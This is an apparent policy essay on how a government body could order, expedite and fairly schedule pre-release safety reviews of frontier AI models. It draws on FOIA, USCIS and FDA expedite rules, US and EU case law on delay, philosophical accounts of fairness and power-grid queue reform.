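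US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for work permits and permanent residence, has a longer list of grounds, including severe financial loss, emergencies, urgent humanitarian reasons, government interests and its own mistakes. USCIS's *Expedite Criteria*, a 2018 version of the list, places the burden of proof on the applicant. A company claiming severe loss may have to document that it risks failing or is considering layoffs, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Meeting a criterion doesn't guarantee faster treatment, because USCIS has discretion to decide on the "totality of the circumstances", a phrase quoted in Nepyork's *USCIS Updates Expedite Request Guidelines for Immigration Cases*. The criteria set no time limit for the decision, and there appears to be no public figure for the share of requests that succeed, so outsiders can't tell how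 strict USCIS is in practice.

The FDA has two tests for urgency. It gives a drug priority review if the drug treats a serious condition and would be a "significant improvement in safety or effectiveness". The FDA then aims to finish in six months instead of ten. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it starts counting only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA can also give a drug a breakthrough designation during development if the company has preliminary clinical evidence that the drug may offer a "substantial improvement over existing therapies", as Citeline's *FDA “Breakthrough Therapy” Designations* puts it. The designation brings more frequent advice from the FDA but has no review deadline of its own.

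| Test | What the applicant must show | Time to decide | Share that gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compelling need (FOIA) | A threat to someone's life or safety, or an urgent need to inform the public | 10 calendar days | About 9% of requests to 22 Justice Department offices, 2023 |
| USCIS expedite criteria | Documents proving a severe loss, an emergency or another listed ground | No limit in the criteria | Not public |
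| FDA priority review | A serious condition and a significant improvement | 60 days | 56% of novel drugs approved in 2024 |
| FDA breakthrough designation | Early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement | 60 days | 39% of requests, 2012 to June 2026 |

The FDA's yearly approval reports show that 31 of 55 novel drugs received priority review in 2023 and 28 of 50 in 2024. Friends of Cancer Research's *Breakthrough Therapies* counts 634 breakthrough designations granted from 1,622 requests. The share granted has not fallen much lately, at least for biological products. FDA's *CBER Breakthrough Therapy Designation Requests Received by Fiscal Year* lists 10 grants and 13 refusals for 2025.

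### Whether a loose threshold fills the fast lane

A grant rate alone doesn't show what share of applications are in the fast lane, because that also depends on how many applicants ask for it. Agencies received 1.7 million FOIA requests in 2025 and made a decision on expediting for fewer than one in twenty. If every agency agreed to expedite 9% of those, about 0.4% of all requests would be in the fast lane. At the FDA, more than half of the novel drugs that reach the market have been through its fast lane.

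A larger share of cases gets priority under the looser test, but the two shares aren't directly comparable. A FOIA request takes little effort to make, whereas a drug company applies only after years of trials, so more of its claims should be good. The FDA's priority share also covers only approved drugs, and weaker drugs may have dropped out before approval.

How officials apply a test can matter as much as its wording. In 2023 the Federal Bureau of Investigation granted 27 of 1,590 expedite requests, under 2%, while the Bureau of Prisons granted 125 of 291, or 43%, under the same statute. In another year, the Bureau of Prisons granted 339 of 500, according to Department of Justice figures. The two offices get different requests, which may explain much of the gap, but an agency that copied the statute's wording could not predict its grant rate from it.

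The FDA can tolerate having many drugs in expedited review because company fees pay for reviewers and ordinary drugs still have a ten-month review target. Even so, Citeline's *FDA’s Breakthrough Designations Face Question Of Review Resources* reported that outsiders worried the popular breakthrough programme was drawing staff away from other applications.

The FDA's wording would work badly for AI because almost every developer of a new frontier model could claim a significant improvement over what is already available. In the earlier queueing example, expediting 60% of applications nearly doubled the wait for the rest. The FDA also tests mainly for importance, which works reasonably well for drugs because people with a serious disease get worse while they wait, so an important drug is usually urgent too. An important AI model may not be urgent, since it may have no users in danger.

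### A threshold for AI reviews

The first FOIA ground is closer to what an AI testing body needs, because it requires an imminent threat to someone in particular. Under a version adapted to AI reviews, officials should expedite an application if waiting its turn is likely to cause identifiable people a specific loss within the ordinary waiting time, and if an earlier review would prevent that loss and no quicker measure would.

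If developers must describe a specific loss to identifiable people, officials can check the claim. For example, an official can phone a hospital to ask whether attackers are using a security flaw, but can't check a claim about "benefits to humanity" this way. The developer shouldn't have to name individuals, but it should be able to say which group is at risk and roughly how many people are in it.

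People nobody can identify in advance suffer just as much as those who can be identified. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will give generously to save one sick child whose story it knows, but show little interest in a tax that would prevent many deaths among strangers. An agency shouldn't build that bias into its rules. But every applicant can make a general claim about helping strangers, such as that a better model will speed up science, so these claims give officials no reason to put one applicant ahead of another. If an applicant has good evidence that its model would bring a larger benefit than its rivals' models, officials can take that into account when they order the ordinary queue.

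The loss must also fall between the dates when an expedited review and an ordinary one would finish. Suppose these are weeks 3 and 8. No review can prevent a loss in week 1, so officials would need some emergency measure, while an ordinary review is early enough for a loss in week 12. In the hospital example, 50 break-ins would happen between weeks 3 and 8, and only those count towards urgency.

Under this part of the rule, more applications qualify as urgent as the backlog grows, because the ordinary wait gets longer and more losses fall within it. If losses were spread evenly over a year, a one-month wait would cover a twelfth of them and a four-month wait a third. The fast lane would therefore fill up when the ordinary queue was already slow. The claims would be genuine, so officials shouldn't reject them, but they could cap the fast lane at, say, a fifth of reviews and start with the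 claims where delay would do the most harm relative to the effort of review.

Officials should count a harm as "likely" at a lower probability when the loss would be larger. A 10% chance that 1,000 clinics lose their records is worse in expectation than a certainty that 50 do.

Approval prevents a loss only if somebody then uses the model in time, which often doesn't happen. After Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, for example, open-source maintainers repaired few of the flaws that the model found. A developer claiming urgency should therefore say who will use the model, for what and from which day, and attach a letter from those users. Nobody can prove in advance what an earlier release would achieve, so a credible plan is a reasonable substitute for proof.

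The last condition, that nothing quicker would prevent the loss, saves the most review time. Users may be able to manage with an older model, or the developer may be able to add a filter or give a few organisations early access. Officials who are short of reviewers may accept an alternative that exists only on paper, so they should have to name it and check that it will be working before the loss occurs.

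The rule omits one strong reason for an early review, that a dangerous model may be about to be released unreviewed. Such a model could harm anyone, and its developer is unlikely to seek priority by calling its own product dangerous. The threshold applies to requests from applicants, so reviewers should use their preliminary tests to move such a model forward on their own initiative.

### Urgency the applicant caused

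A developer may face an emergency because it applied late. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has faced the same problem with requests to expedite. Its 2018 criteria did not address lateness, but by June 2021 a claim of severe financial loss failed if the urgency was "the result of the petitioner's or applicant's failure" to file or answer questions on time, according to AILA's *USCIS Issues Updated Policy Guidance on Criteria for Expedite Requests* (2021). The Asylumist's *Expediting Your Case with USCIS* quotes another version, which requires the request to expedite itself to be made within a reasonable time.

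The service applied this condition to financial loss but not to emergencies or humanitarian reasons. The distinction makes sense for AI too. An application can wait if the developer's lateness would cost only the developer money, but if hospitals would suffer, refusing an urgent review would punish them for the developer's lateness.

Developers could exploit this by delaying an urgent product's application until officials had to review it first. Officials could deter them without hurting the hospitals by expediting the late application and moving the developer's next ordinary application back by the number of places the late one gained. A developer that applied late because it had only just learned of the attack should face no penalty.

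### Six claims a developer might make

**A defensive tool for flaws that attackers are now using** can qualify as urgent, though less easily than it seems. If the company that maintains the hospitals' software can get the model today as a trusted partner, it can write one repair for all of them, and the general release can wait. Under the American order, however, trusted partners get a model only after the government's period of access, so the review itself delays the repair. Officials should expedite the tests that matter for a limited release and leave the rest for later.

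An application to replace a deployed model with a retrained version that fixes a safety fault should go to the front of the queue, because the public is using the faulty version in the meantime. Suppose users have found a way round the safeguards of a hosted model and are using it for fraud. The developer can often respond within hours by adding a filter or switching off a feature, and it shouldn't have to wait for a reviewer to do so. If the only remedy is to retrain the model, the new version needs a review because retraining can introduce other faults. Officials should check whether the application also includes new capabilities. If a developer submits a fix together with a better coding system, officials should expedite the fix and require the developer to submit the coding system separately.

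An urgency claim for a medical-research model is the hardest to refuse. Suppose a disease kills 500 people a week, and there is a 2% chance that the model will lead to a treatment that prevents half of those deaths. If each week of delay to the model delayed the treatment by a week, the expected loss would be five lives. But the treatment would also need years of laboratory work and trials, and researchers can use existing models while they wait. If a week's delay to the model delayed the treatment by only half a day, the expected loss would be about 0.4 lives. That is still serious, and a good reason to place the model early in the ordinary queue if the evidence supports the figures. The model would qualify for the fast lane if researchers needed it by a particular date, for example because a committee was due to choose a vaccine strain in five weeks during an outbreak.

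**An announced launch date** should not make an application urgent, because developers choose these dates and can change them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks because its safeguards weren't ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei called such delays costly, but the sales at risk were Anthropic's own. If officials treated launch dates as urgent, every developer would announce an early one. Customers who have planned around a date can usually keep using their current model. If the developer is about to retire that model, officials should ask the developer to keep it running.

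**A rival's imminent release.** The applicant may lose customers for good, but the public can use the rival's model in the meantime. Both developers can also make the same claim. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each cited the other's launch on 22 September as a reason to go first, officials would have had no way to choose between them, and granting both requests would only have delayed everyone else. A developer might argue that its model is safer than the rival's and would draw users away from it, but it would need evidence that many people would switch within the few weeks an expedited review saves.

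**A foreign competitor is ahead, or catching up.** This argument has support in the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a prevailing belief there that the United States must outpace China. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

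Even if they are right, the argument applies to every American developer, so it supports hiring more reviewers or shortening reviews, not putting one American company ahead of another. National considerations already affect which country's reviewers go first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to let American testers finish before giving UK AISI access to the models they launched on 22 September.

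The argument is strongest when it concerns research, because the reported limits on staff access during an American review could slow a developer's work on its next model. Allowing wider internal access under close monitoring would address that delay more directly than moving the application up the queue, but it would also bring back some of the risk the limits are meant to reduce.

A military or security agency might still need a particular model by a particular date. In that case the agency should make the request itself, as USCIS required in 2018 for requests based on the national interest. Those requests also had to state that delay would be detrimental to the government. An agency requesting a faster AI review should also have to say what a delay would prevent it from doing. USCIS now generally defers to the other agency's assessment, according to the National Law Review, but deferring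 would be risky for AI. In 2026, the government's decision to block Anthropic's models owed more to a struggle for influence around the president than to the testing centre's findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### A cut-off or a points score

An agency could expedite only the applications that meet every condition, or it could award points for each condition and expedite the applications with the highest totals. Scoring seems fairer to an applicant that narrowly misses one condition, but it lets a high mark on one condition make up for a zero on another, which makes no sense when each condition is necessary.

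Suppose officials give up to five points each for the size of the loss, its likelihood, its timing, and whether an earlier review would prevent it, then add the points. An application with 5, 5, 5 and 0 totals 15, while one with 3 for everything totals 12. The first is reviewed sooner, even though an earlier review wouldn't prevent the loss. Multiplying the points gives 0 and 81, which puts the applications in the right order, but the result still depends on how officials chose the scale. Developers' lawyers would also soon learn which phrases earn points.

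A cut-off is better for deciding which applications enter the fast lane. If several are in it at once, officials can compare how much harm delaying each one would cause and how much work its review would take, as they would in any short queue.

Officials will expedite some applications that aren't urgent and fail to expedite some that are. The earlier queueing example, in which a fifth of applications are urgent, gives a rough idea of the harm from each mistake. In that example, an expedited application waits about one month and an ordinary one nearly five. Each month of delay causes 5 units of harm for an urgent application and 1 unit for any other.

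If officials wrongly refuse an urgent application, it waits 3.8 months longer and loses 19 units. The other applications together wait 3.8 months less, which saves them about 4.5 units, so the net loss is about 14.5 units. If officials wrongly expedite an ordinary application, it waits 3.8 months less and the others together wait 3.8 months more. Almost all of that added delay falls on applications that lose the same amount per month as the expedited one, so the net loss is only about 0.7 units. A wrong refusal therefore does about twenty times as much harm as a wrong approval, and on these numbers officials should grant any request that has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine.

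That calculation omits how developers would respond to the very lax test it seems to favour. If weak claims succeeded, everyone would make them, and a fast lane containing every application would be no faster than an ordinary queue. Even if the net harm is small, accepting a weak claim also benefits one applicant by delaying others who waited their turn and whose claims were at least as good.

The agency should therefore expedite reviews only to prevent certain kinds of loss, but accept some uncertainty about whether the loss will occur. It should refuse requests based on a launch date or a rival's plans, however well the developer documents them. If a hospital is under attack, a signed statement and a telephone call should be enough, even if some doubt remains. If the statement was knowingly false, officials could refuse to expedite anything from that developer for a year unless another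 body confirms the emergency.

Reviewers also have to decide quickly whether an application is urgent. In 2025 agencies decided 91% of requests for expedited FOIA processing within ten days, but the average decision took 25 days. If that average covers all requests, the late decisions took more than six months on average, by which time many of the emergencies must have passed. Even ten days would use up a third of the American government's 30 days of access. An agency with a few dozen applications a year could reasonably promise an answer in two working days.

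## The interests of applicants who are made to wait

When an agency expedites one application, other developers wait longer, although they have done nothing wrong. Only losses to other people count towards the threshold for urgency, so most of what these developers lose is excluded. Officials still have to justify imposing those losses, and they can reduce some of them without changing the order of reviews.

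### What a delayed developer loses

The most obvious loss is revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a month, and running it for customers would cost half that. A month's delay costs the developer $25 million in profit. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, the developer never recovers that money. If the successor will also come a month late, the developer makes the same sales a month later and loses little more than the interest on the delayed profit.

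A developer may also pay for computing and staff that it can't use. If it has reserved 10,000 chips for the new model at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days costs $14.4 million. It would probably use most of those chips to run older models or train the next one, so officials should doubt a claim for the full amount. Researchers may be harder to move to other work if they have only limited access to the model under review, as is reportedly the case in the American framework.

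A wait that a large company can absorb may bankrupt a small one. A company with $12 million in the bank that loses $3 million a month will run out of money in four months, before a review that starts in the fifth. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet makes the milder point that established developers can absorb a review more easily than smaller competitors. If the small company fails, the public is also harmed by the loss of competition. But officials can't easily tell whether investors would have kept the company going, and a rule that favoured companies close to bankruptcy would reward them for running out of cash. A fixed review date might help more, since investors are more willing to lend for a known period.

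Larger companies also need to plan. Launches take months to prepare, as TechTarget notes, because developers coordinate them with product releases and customers' own deployments. Suppose one developer knows it will wait eight weeks, while another has an equal chance of waiting four weeks or twelve. The average wait is the same, but the second developer doesn't know which date to prepare for. If it prepares to launch in week 4, it has a 50% chance of paying to keep everything ready for eight more weeks, and if it prepares for week 12, it has the same chance of leaving a reviewed model unused for eight weeks.

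Delay can also harm the developer's customers. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if the next release fixes a known bug, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the bug for another month. Small companies may have to take engineers off other work to get round it. For most customers the delay matters less. George Ng of GGWP, a content-moderation company, told TechTarget that businesses already have highly capable models for tasks such as reviewing documents, though he thought users in cybersecurity and defence might be more sensitive to delay. Officials should count customers' losses when they estimate the harm from delay, but not again as an interest of the developer, because those losses fall on people other than the applicant.

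Finally, a developer has an interest in being treated like everyone else, even when unequal treatment does it no other harm. Hayes and colleagues report that some policy analysts worry the government could use its say over early access against companies that fall out of favour. A developer that can't see why a rival was reviewed first can't tell whether this has happened to it.

### Sales that pass to a rival

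Much of a delayed developer's lost revenue goes to rivals. Suppose customers spend $40 million of the $50 million in lost sales on a rival's model and don't spend the other $10 million. If the rival also keeps half of its sales as profit, it gains $20 million. The delayed developer loses $25 million, but the two companies together lose only $5 million. Customers lose something too, because they preferred the delayed model.

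One reason to leave the $20 million out of the delay cost is that counting it would favour the company with the most customers, since that company has the most to lose. It would then get the earlier review, keep its customers and have an even stronger claim next time.

One reason to count the interests of applicants who are made to wait is that the government causes their losses. A company has grounds for complaint if it loses customers because an official happened to open a rival's file first, rather than because the rival's product was better. If companies often lost customers this way, they would also have less reason to invest in better models, or to submit to a voluntary review when a competitor could skip it. And if customers move to a model that nobody has reviewed, the public may be less safe.

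These arguments don't show that lost sales should affect the order of reviews. Either of two rival developers could complain equally about losing sales to the other if it had to wait, so the complaint can't settle which should go first. It does support treating them alike, limiting how long either can wait, and applying the same duty to every developer. If customers would switch to an unreviewed and more dangerous model, officials should count the danger as harm to others and leave out the lost sales.

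### How much of a lead a review takes

Developers worry about delays of a few weeks because a technical lead doesn't last long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and has measured how long each leading model kept the top place. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days. A 30-day review is about 60% as long as that median lead.

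A review may take away less than 60% of the lead, because rivals may have to wait too. Suppose model A is finished on day 0, and another company finishes a better model, B, on day 49. A leads from its release until B's.

| A's wait | B's wait | A's time in the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 49 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 49 days |
| 30 days | None | 19 days |
| 60 days | None | None |
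| 30 days | 60 days | 79 days |

If both models wait 30 days, model A keeps its whole lead over the other, although the public gets both a month later. If only model A waits, it loses most of that lead. Developers therefore have more reason to object to a short wait that their rivals don't face than to a longer one that their rivals also face.

The index also measures something narrower than commercial advantage. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, including some within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. A company can also lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days and its successor GPT-5 for 61, so OpenAI was on top for 119 days in a row before it replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5 Pro. Customers who have built products on one company's models don't switch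 every time the ranking changes. Most models never lead the index, and for a cheap model that sells steadily for a year, 30 days is 8% of that time.

### American law on delay

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and courts to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". A developer could hardly use it against today's reviewers. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires an agency to take, and no law requires the government to finish a voluntary review. The case law on delay would matter if Congress made approval compulsory, as the MONITOR Act would.

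The leading case concerned telephone charges. Consumer groups complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent almost five years failing to decide whether AT&T owed its customers a refund. Judge Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, drew six factors from earlier decisions:

1. An agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has set a timetable, it may define what is reasonable.
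3. Delays that might be acceptable in economic regulation are less so when human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider how speeding up one matter would affect the agency's other priorities.
5. It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how much.
6. It doesn't need to find that the agency behaved improperly.

Edwards admitted that the standard was vague. He didn't apply it to the FCC, which had promised to move quickly. Instead, the court ordered the agency to state within 30 days when it expected to decide, and then to report its progress every 60 days. The consumer groups got dates and no decision, but this was still more than they had got from the FCC in five years.

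The fourth factor matters most for a queue. In 1990 the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to make the FDA decide 23 of its applications at once. The law gave the FDA 180 days for each, and Barr estimated it was taking 336 on average. Citeline's *BARR's ATTEMPT TO FORCE FASTER ANDA REVIEWS DENIED BY APPELLATE COURT* reports that in April 1991 the judges agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to intervene. Putting Barr first, they wrote, "simply moves all others back one space and produces no net gain". They might have intervened if Barr had shown that the FDA had singled it out for mistreatment.

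The "no net gain" argument works if everyone in the queue has an equally good case, as the judges assumed of the generic drug makers. If delaying one application does much more harm than delaying the others, moving it forward produces a net gain. The judges thought the FDA, which could see all its projects, was better placed than a court to make such comparisons. Barr's case is therefore an argument against letting courts, but not the agency, reorder a queue.

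A later case involved reviewers who were scarce for much the same reason as those who test AI models. The Mashpee Wampanoag of Cape Cod wanted the government to recognise them as a tribe, which took a team of a historian, an anthropologist and a genealogist to review. The agency averaged fewer than 11 people for this work, and its oversight body estimated that clearing the list of petitions might take 15 years. After five years on the list, the Mashpee were third in line. A lower court ordered a decision within a year, but Ginsburg (2003), in *Mashpee Wampanoag Tribal Council, Inc. v. Norton*, sent the case back because the lower court had ignored the other petitioners. He wrote that no fixed number of months makes a delay unlawful, and that it depends largely on how complex the task is, how significant and permanent the outcome would be, and what resources the agency has.

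The Mashpee had argued that the agency no longer really followed arrival order, because it had not appealed when a court let another group go to the front. Ginsburg rejected this because that group claimed past government recognition and could point to a special rule for such cases. By the same reasoning, an AI testing body could move one application forward for a stated reason without having to abandon arrival order for everyone else.

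Courts have since given so much weight to the order of the queue that hardship rarely outweighs it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Mukkavilli v. Jaddou* (2024), an investor from India had waited almost two years for an immigration decision when he sued. He couldn't visit his ailing parents, and he said the wait was making his wife's migraines worse. The judges sympathised and accepted that the health and harm factors favoured him. He still lost, because the agency was following a rational order and ruling for him would have moved him ahead of people who had applied earlier. In *Perez Correa Camarena v. Noem*, another investor lost after waiting almost two years, even though Congress had set a goal of 120 days.

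In July 2026 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, took a similar view of a business dispute in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission*. Pay-television companies had waited three months for the FCC to rule on their challenge to a decision by its staff, and the FCC expected to act by the end of the year. The judges said they would step in only if a delay was "egregious". This one wasn't, because Congress had set no deadline and another court's order already protected much of what the companies wanted. Three months is almost twice the median lead in Epoch's data, so a developer could lose its whole lead before a court stepped in.

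Applicants have done better when an agency stopped deciding altogether. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump told agencies to suspend new permits for wind energy. Because permitting had stopped, nobody in the case that followed was asking to be moved ahead of other applicants. That December, Saris (2025), in *State of New York v. Trump*, struck the suspension down. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), she found that the government had broken its duty to decide within a reasonable time and had ignored how far applicants had relied on its earlier practice. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* notes that her decision still stands.

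Applicants can also avoid the problem by suing as a group. In 2019, Afghans and Iraqis who had worked for the US government and were waiting for visas won a ruling of unreasonable delay (D.C. Circuit, 2024). They sued on behalf of a whole class of applicants, so the court could grant relief without moving one of them ahead of the rest. AI developers could do the same if an agency fell behind with everyone's reviews, though if the case took a year, newer models would have replaced the ones under review by the time it ended.

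Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the six factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective" and propose that courts examine more systematically how an agency works and what deadlines Congress has set. Until they do, American courts are likely to protect a developer's place in the queue much better than its launch date. Anyone who wants a limit on waiting would have to put it in the review system's rules.

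### The European right to a decision in reasonable time

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles every person, including a company, to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It also gives them the right to be heard before an institution takes a measure that would harm them, to see their own file and to be given reasons for the institution's decisions.

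EU courts don't set a fixed number of weeks after which a delay becomes unreasonable either. They consider what is at stake for the applicant, how complex the case is and how both sides have behaved. If an institution fails to take a decision that it owes someone, that person can formally call on it to act, and can go to court if it doesn't respond within two months. This is slow for an AI developer, but the formal call requires no judge and puts the delay on record.

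The AI Act creates no approval queue, so these rights would matter mainly if the European Commission restricted a model and then took months to decide whether the developer had fixed it.

### Fair ways to order equal claims

Courts can decide whether a delay is lawful, but that doesn't settle what would be fair. The philosopher John Broome gives a useful account of fairness in his essay *Fairness* (1990). On his account, a person has a claim to something if we have a duty to that particular person to provide it. Other reasons for providing it, such as that doing so would be best overall, are not claims. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims deserve equal satisfaction, and a weaker claim deserves less but not nothing.

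A developer that has submitted a complete application has a claim to a review, because the government is making it wait for one. Its claim is stronger if it has already waited a long time, if officials promised it a date, or if they lost its file. Higher expected profits don't strengthen the claim, since the government doesn't owe any company a larger income than its rivals.

Reviewing models in order of arrival is attractive because applicants can check the order against a date stamp and officials can't easily change it to favour a friend. It also gives some weight to the time applicants have already waited. However, Tyler John and Joseph Millum argue in *First Come, First Served?* (2020) that waiting time has no moral importance of its own, although it can matter indirectly. Arriving first in an AI queue isn't much of an achievement, since it may only mean that a developer had more lawyers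 to prepare the file. A race for first place would also encourage developers to submit unfinished models.

Reviewing in order of arrival is most arbitrary when applications arrive close together. Anthropic and OpenAI had launches 90 minutes apart on 22 September. If they had applied for review that close together, and each review took four weeks, the later applicant would have been put four weeks behind.

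A lottery would be fairer in such a case. Broome argues that when claims are equal and only one person can have the good, the others can at least have an equal chance of it, which partially satisfies their claims. An agency could treat all complete applications that arrive in the same week as tied and draw lots among them, which would also remove the reason to rush. It should give each developer only one entry. Otherwise, in a draw between two developers, one that submitted three versions of its model would raise its chance of coming first from a half to three-quarters.

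In a lottery, developers can't plan around the result until the draw has taken place, and the same developer can lose repeatedly. The chance of losing five two-way draws in a row is about 3%. Because the same few developers keep coming back, the agency can improve on a fresh draw each time by letting the loser of one draw go first the next time it is tied. Over a few rounds, each developer then gets roughly equal treatment as well as an equal chance.

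None of this helps much when claims are unequal. A weighted lottery could give an application with twice as strong a claim as another a two-in-three chance of going first. But if the stronger claim comes from patients in a hospital under attack, it would be wrong to leave them a one-in-three chance of waiting for the sake of a software company. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness. The patients also have a claim to the government's protection, so fairness is also a reason to put them first.

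### Whether harm to others always comes first

When officials compare two applications, a serious and likely harm to outsiders should outweigh a developer's earlier place in the queue. It is less clear that it should do so every time. Suppose that reviews take four weeks and a new urgent application arrives every four weeks. If officials always review the urgent one first, each decision looks right by itself, but the same developer bears every delay and its ordinary application is never reviewed.

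Someone who cares only about total harm would accept this outcome. They would count the developer's loss each time, but the harm to outsiders is always greater. A rule that stopped the sequence would allow a larger harm in order to prevent a smaller one.

The developer can reply that the government caused its loss by requiring the review and then hiring too few people to do it. The public benefits from the urgent reviews, so it should bear more of the burden. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government should compensate people whose property it takes because a few people shouldn't have to carry a burden that belongs to everyone. A delayed review would rarely count as taking property, but the moral argument is much the same.

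The reply is a good reason to limit how much one developer has to bear, but not to let attackers into 40 more hospitals over four weeks so that a developer can have its turn. The agency can hold to the limit against most urgent applications and make an exception when delaying one would threaten lives or safety. Whenever it makes an exception, it should help the delayed developer in some other way, such as borrowing evaluators from another agency, paying an approved outside body to do the review, or allowing a conditional release if the model is suitable for one.

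### Setting the maximum wait

A maximum wait can protect developers from being overtaken too often, but not from a shortage of reviewers. It should therefore be longer than the wait they would face if applications were reviewed in order of arrival. Otherwise, a busy month would put everyone over the limit even if nobody had been overtaken.

One way to set a maximum wait is to estimate, on the day an application arrives, how long it would wait if applications were reviewed in arrival order, and then add the length of two average reviews. Suppose the current review has two weeks left, two other applications are ahead, and reviews average four weeks. The new application would wait 10 weeks in arrival order, so its maximum wait is 18 weeks. Two urgent applications can overtake it, but a third can't unless the agency uses the emergency exception.

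Eighteen weeks is more than twice the median lead in Epoch's data, so this guarantee would do little for a developer whose advantage is being ahead. With one-week reviews and half a week left on the current one, the same method gives a maximum of four and a half weeks. Shorter reviews would help delayed developers more than a stricter limit would.

The limit also makes some urgent applicants wait. If three ordinary applications have reached their maximum, the next urgent one may have to wait 12 weeks while all three are reviewed. Allowing only one overtaking instead of two would protect ordinary applicants better, but their applications would reach the maximum sooner. Two seems a reasonable starting point if about a fifth of reviews are urgent, though the agency would have to adjust it once it had data on real arrivals.

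### Dates, reasons and a second look

An agency can give a delayed developer an estimated start date with almost no reviewing time. When it accepts the application, it should give a range, such as 3 to 20 March, and the date the maximum wait ends. It should update the range every week and whenever another application moves ahead of the developer's. Reports every 60 days, which Edwards ordered from the FCC, would be far too slow here. The agency should tell the developer how many reviews are ahead of its own but not whose they are, since a rival's place in the queue could reveal its launch plans.

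When officials move an application ahead of others, they should tell the developers who must wait why, and roughly how much longer the wait will be. Two sentences may be enough, for example saying that a model meant to stop an active attack on hospitals will be reviewed first, and that this will add about three weeks. American agencies already have to state their grounds briefly when they refuse a written request in a proceeding, which would cover a developer whose request for priority was refused. They should also give reasons to developers whose applications they move back. If the reason is classified, the agency can give it to one of the developer's employees who has a security clearance.

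The developer should then have a chance to respond, because it may know something the officials don't. Its own model might also contain an urgent repair, or an existing tool might protect the hospitals without a review. If the urgent review won't start for several days, the agency can hear the response first. In an emergency, it can start the review and hear the response afterwards, while there is still time to change who goes next.

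A developer that still thinks the decision is wrong should be able to ask someone who wasn't involved in it to reconsider. Five working days should be enough to check whether officials applied the written test, got the facts right and treated similar applications alike. The developer should never lose its place for asking. If officials find a mistake, they should usually let the current review finish and then review the developer's application next.

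## Screening, grouping and sharing reviews

Changing the order of reviews mostly moves delay from one developer to another. To shorten the wait for everyone, an agency must spend less time on each review or get more people to do them. It can do either without deciding whose model matters more. American power-grid operators have tried several ways to shorten waits, on a far larger scale than any AI testing body.

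### The queue for grid connections

A company that wants to connect a new power plant to the American grid must wait while the local grid operator studies whether the wires can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. Operators traditionally studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. This worked while they received few requests, many of them for large plants, but then developers of solar, wind and battery projects began to apply in much greater numbers.

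The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most of these operators. At the end of 2022, FERC counted more than 10,000 active requests for over 2,000 gigawatts of capacity, and 68% of the 2,179 studies that operators completed that year were late. The American Public Power Association quoted FERC's chairman describing waits of more than five years.

Many requests were speculative, because developers could hold a place in the queue without showing that they could build anything. About 80% of projects eventually withdraw, according to Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory figures in PV Tech's *US grid reforms have boosted project agreement rates*. If a large plant that would have helped pay for a new line withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies of the plants behind it in the queue.

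In July 2023 FERC issued Order No. 2023, which replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". Operators must now study requests in groups, called clusters, and finish each cluster study within 150 days. Applicants must show that they control 90% of the land they need, and they must pay a deposit. Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023* gives the deposit for a plant of between 20 and 80 megawatts as $35,000 plus $1,000 per megawatt, so a 50-megawatt plant pays $85,000. Applicants pay further deposits as the studies proceed, and an applicant that leaves the queue pays a penalty if its departure delays other applicants or raises their costs. Operators also pay penalties if they finish a study late. Before the order, they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to meet deadlines.

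Applicants have since left in large numbers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that withdrawals of unviable projects were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2022, while new entries were 9% lower, according to PV Tech. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports withdrawals of 733 gigawatts in 2025 and 245 in the first half of 2026. S&P Global (2026) found that California's queue had halved, from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026.

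The order didn't cause all of this. Interconnection.fyi also attributes the upheaval of 2025 to a new tax law, supply shortages and the data-centre boom. The queue grew over the same three years in the Southwest Power Pool, a group of central states that the order covers.

A queue can also get shorter without serious applicants waiting less. In September 2026 S&P Global (2026) reported that more than 22% of queued capacity had an approved connection agreement, and took the increase as an early sign that the reforms were working. But the share also rises when projects without agreements withdraw. If 100 of 500 gigawatts have agreements and 50 of the other 400 withdraw, the share rises from 20% to 22%, although nobody has received an agreement any sooner. The better test would be the time from a complete application to a signed agreement, which none of these figures measures.

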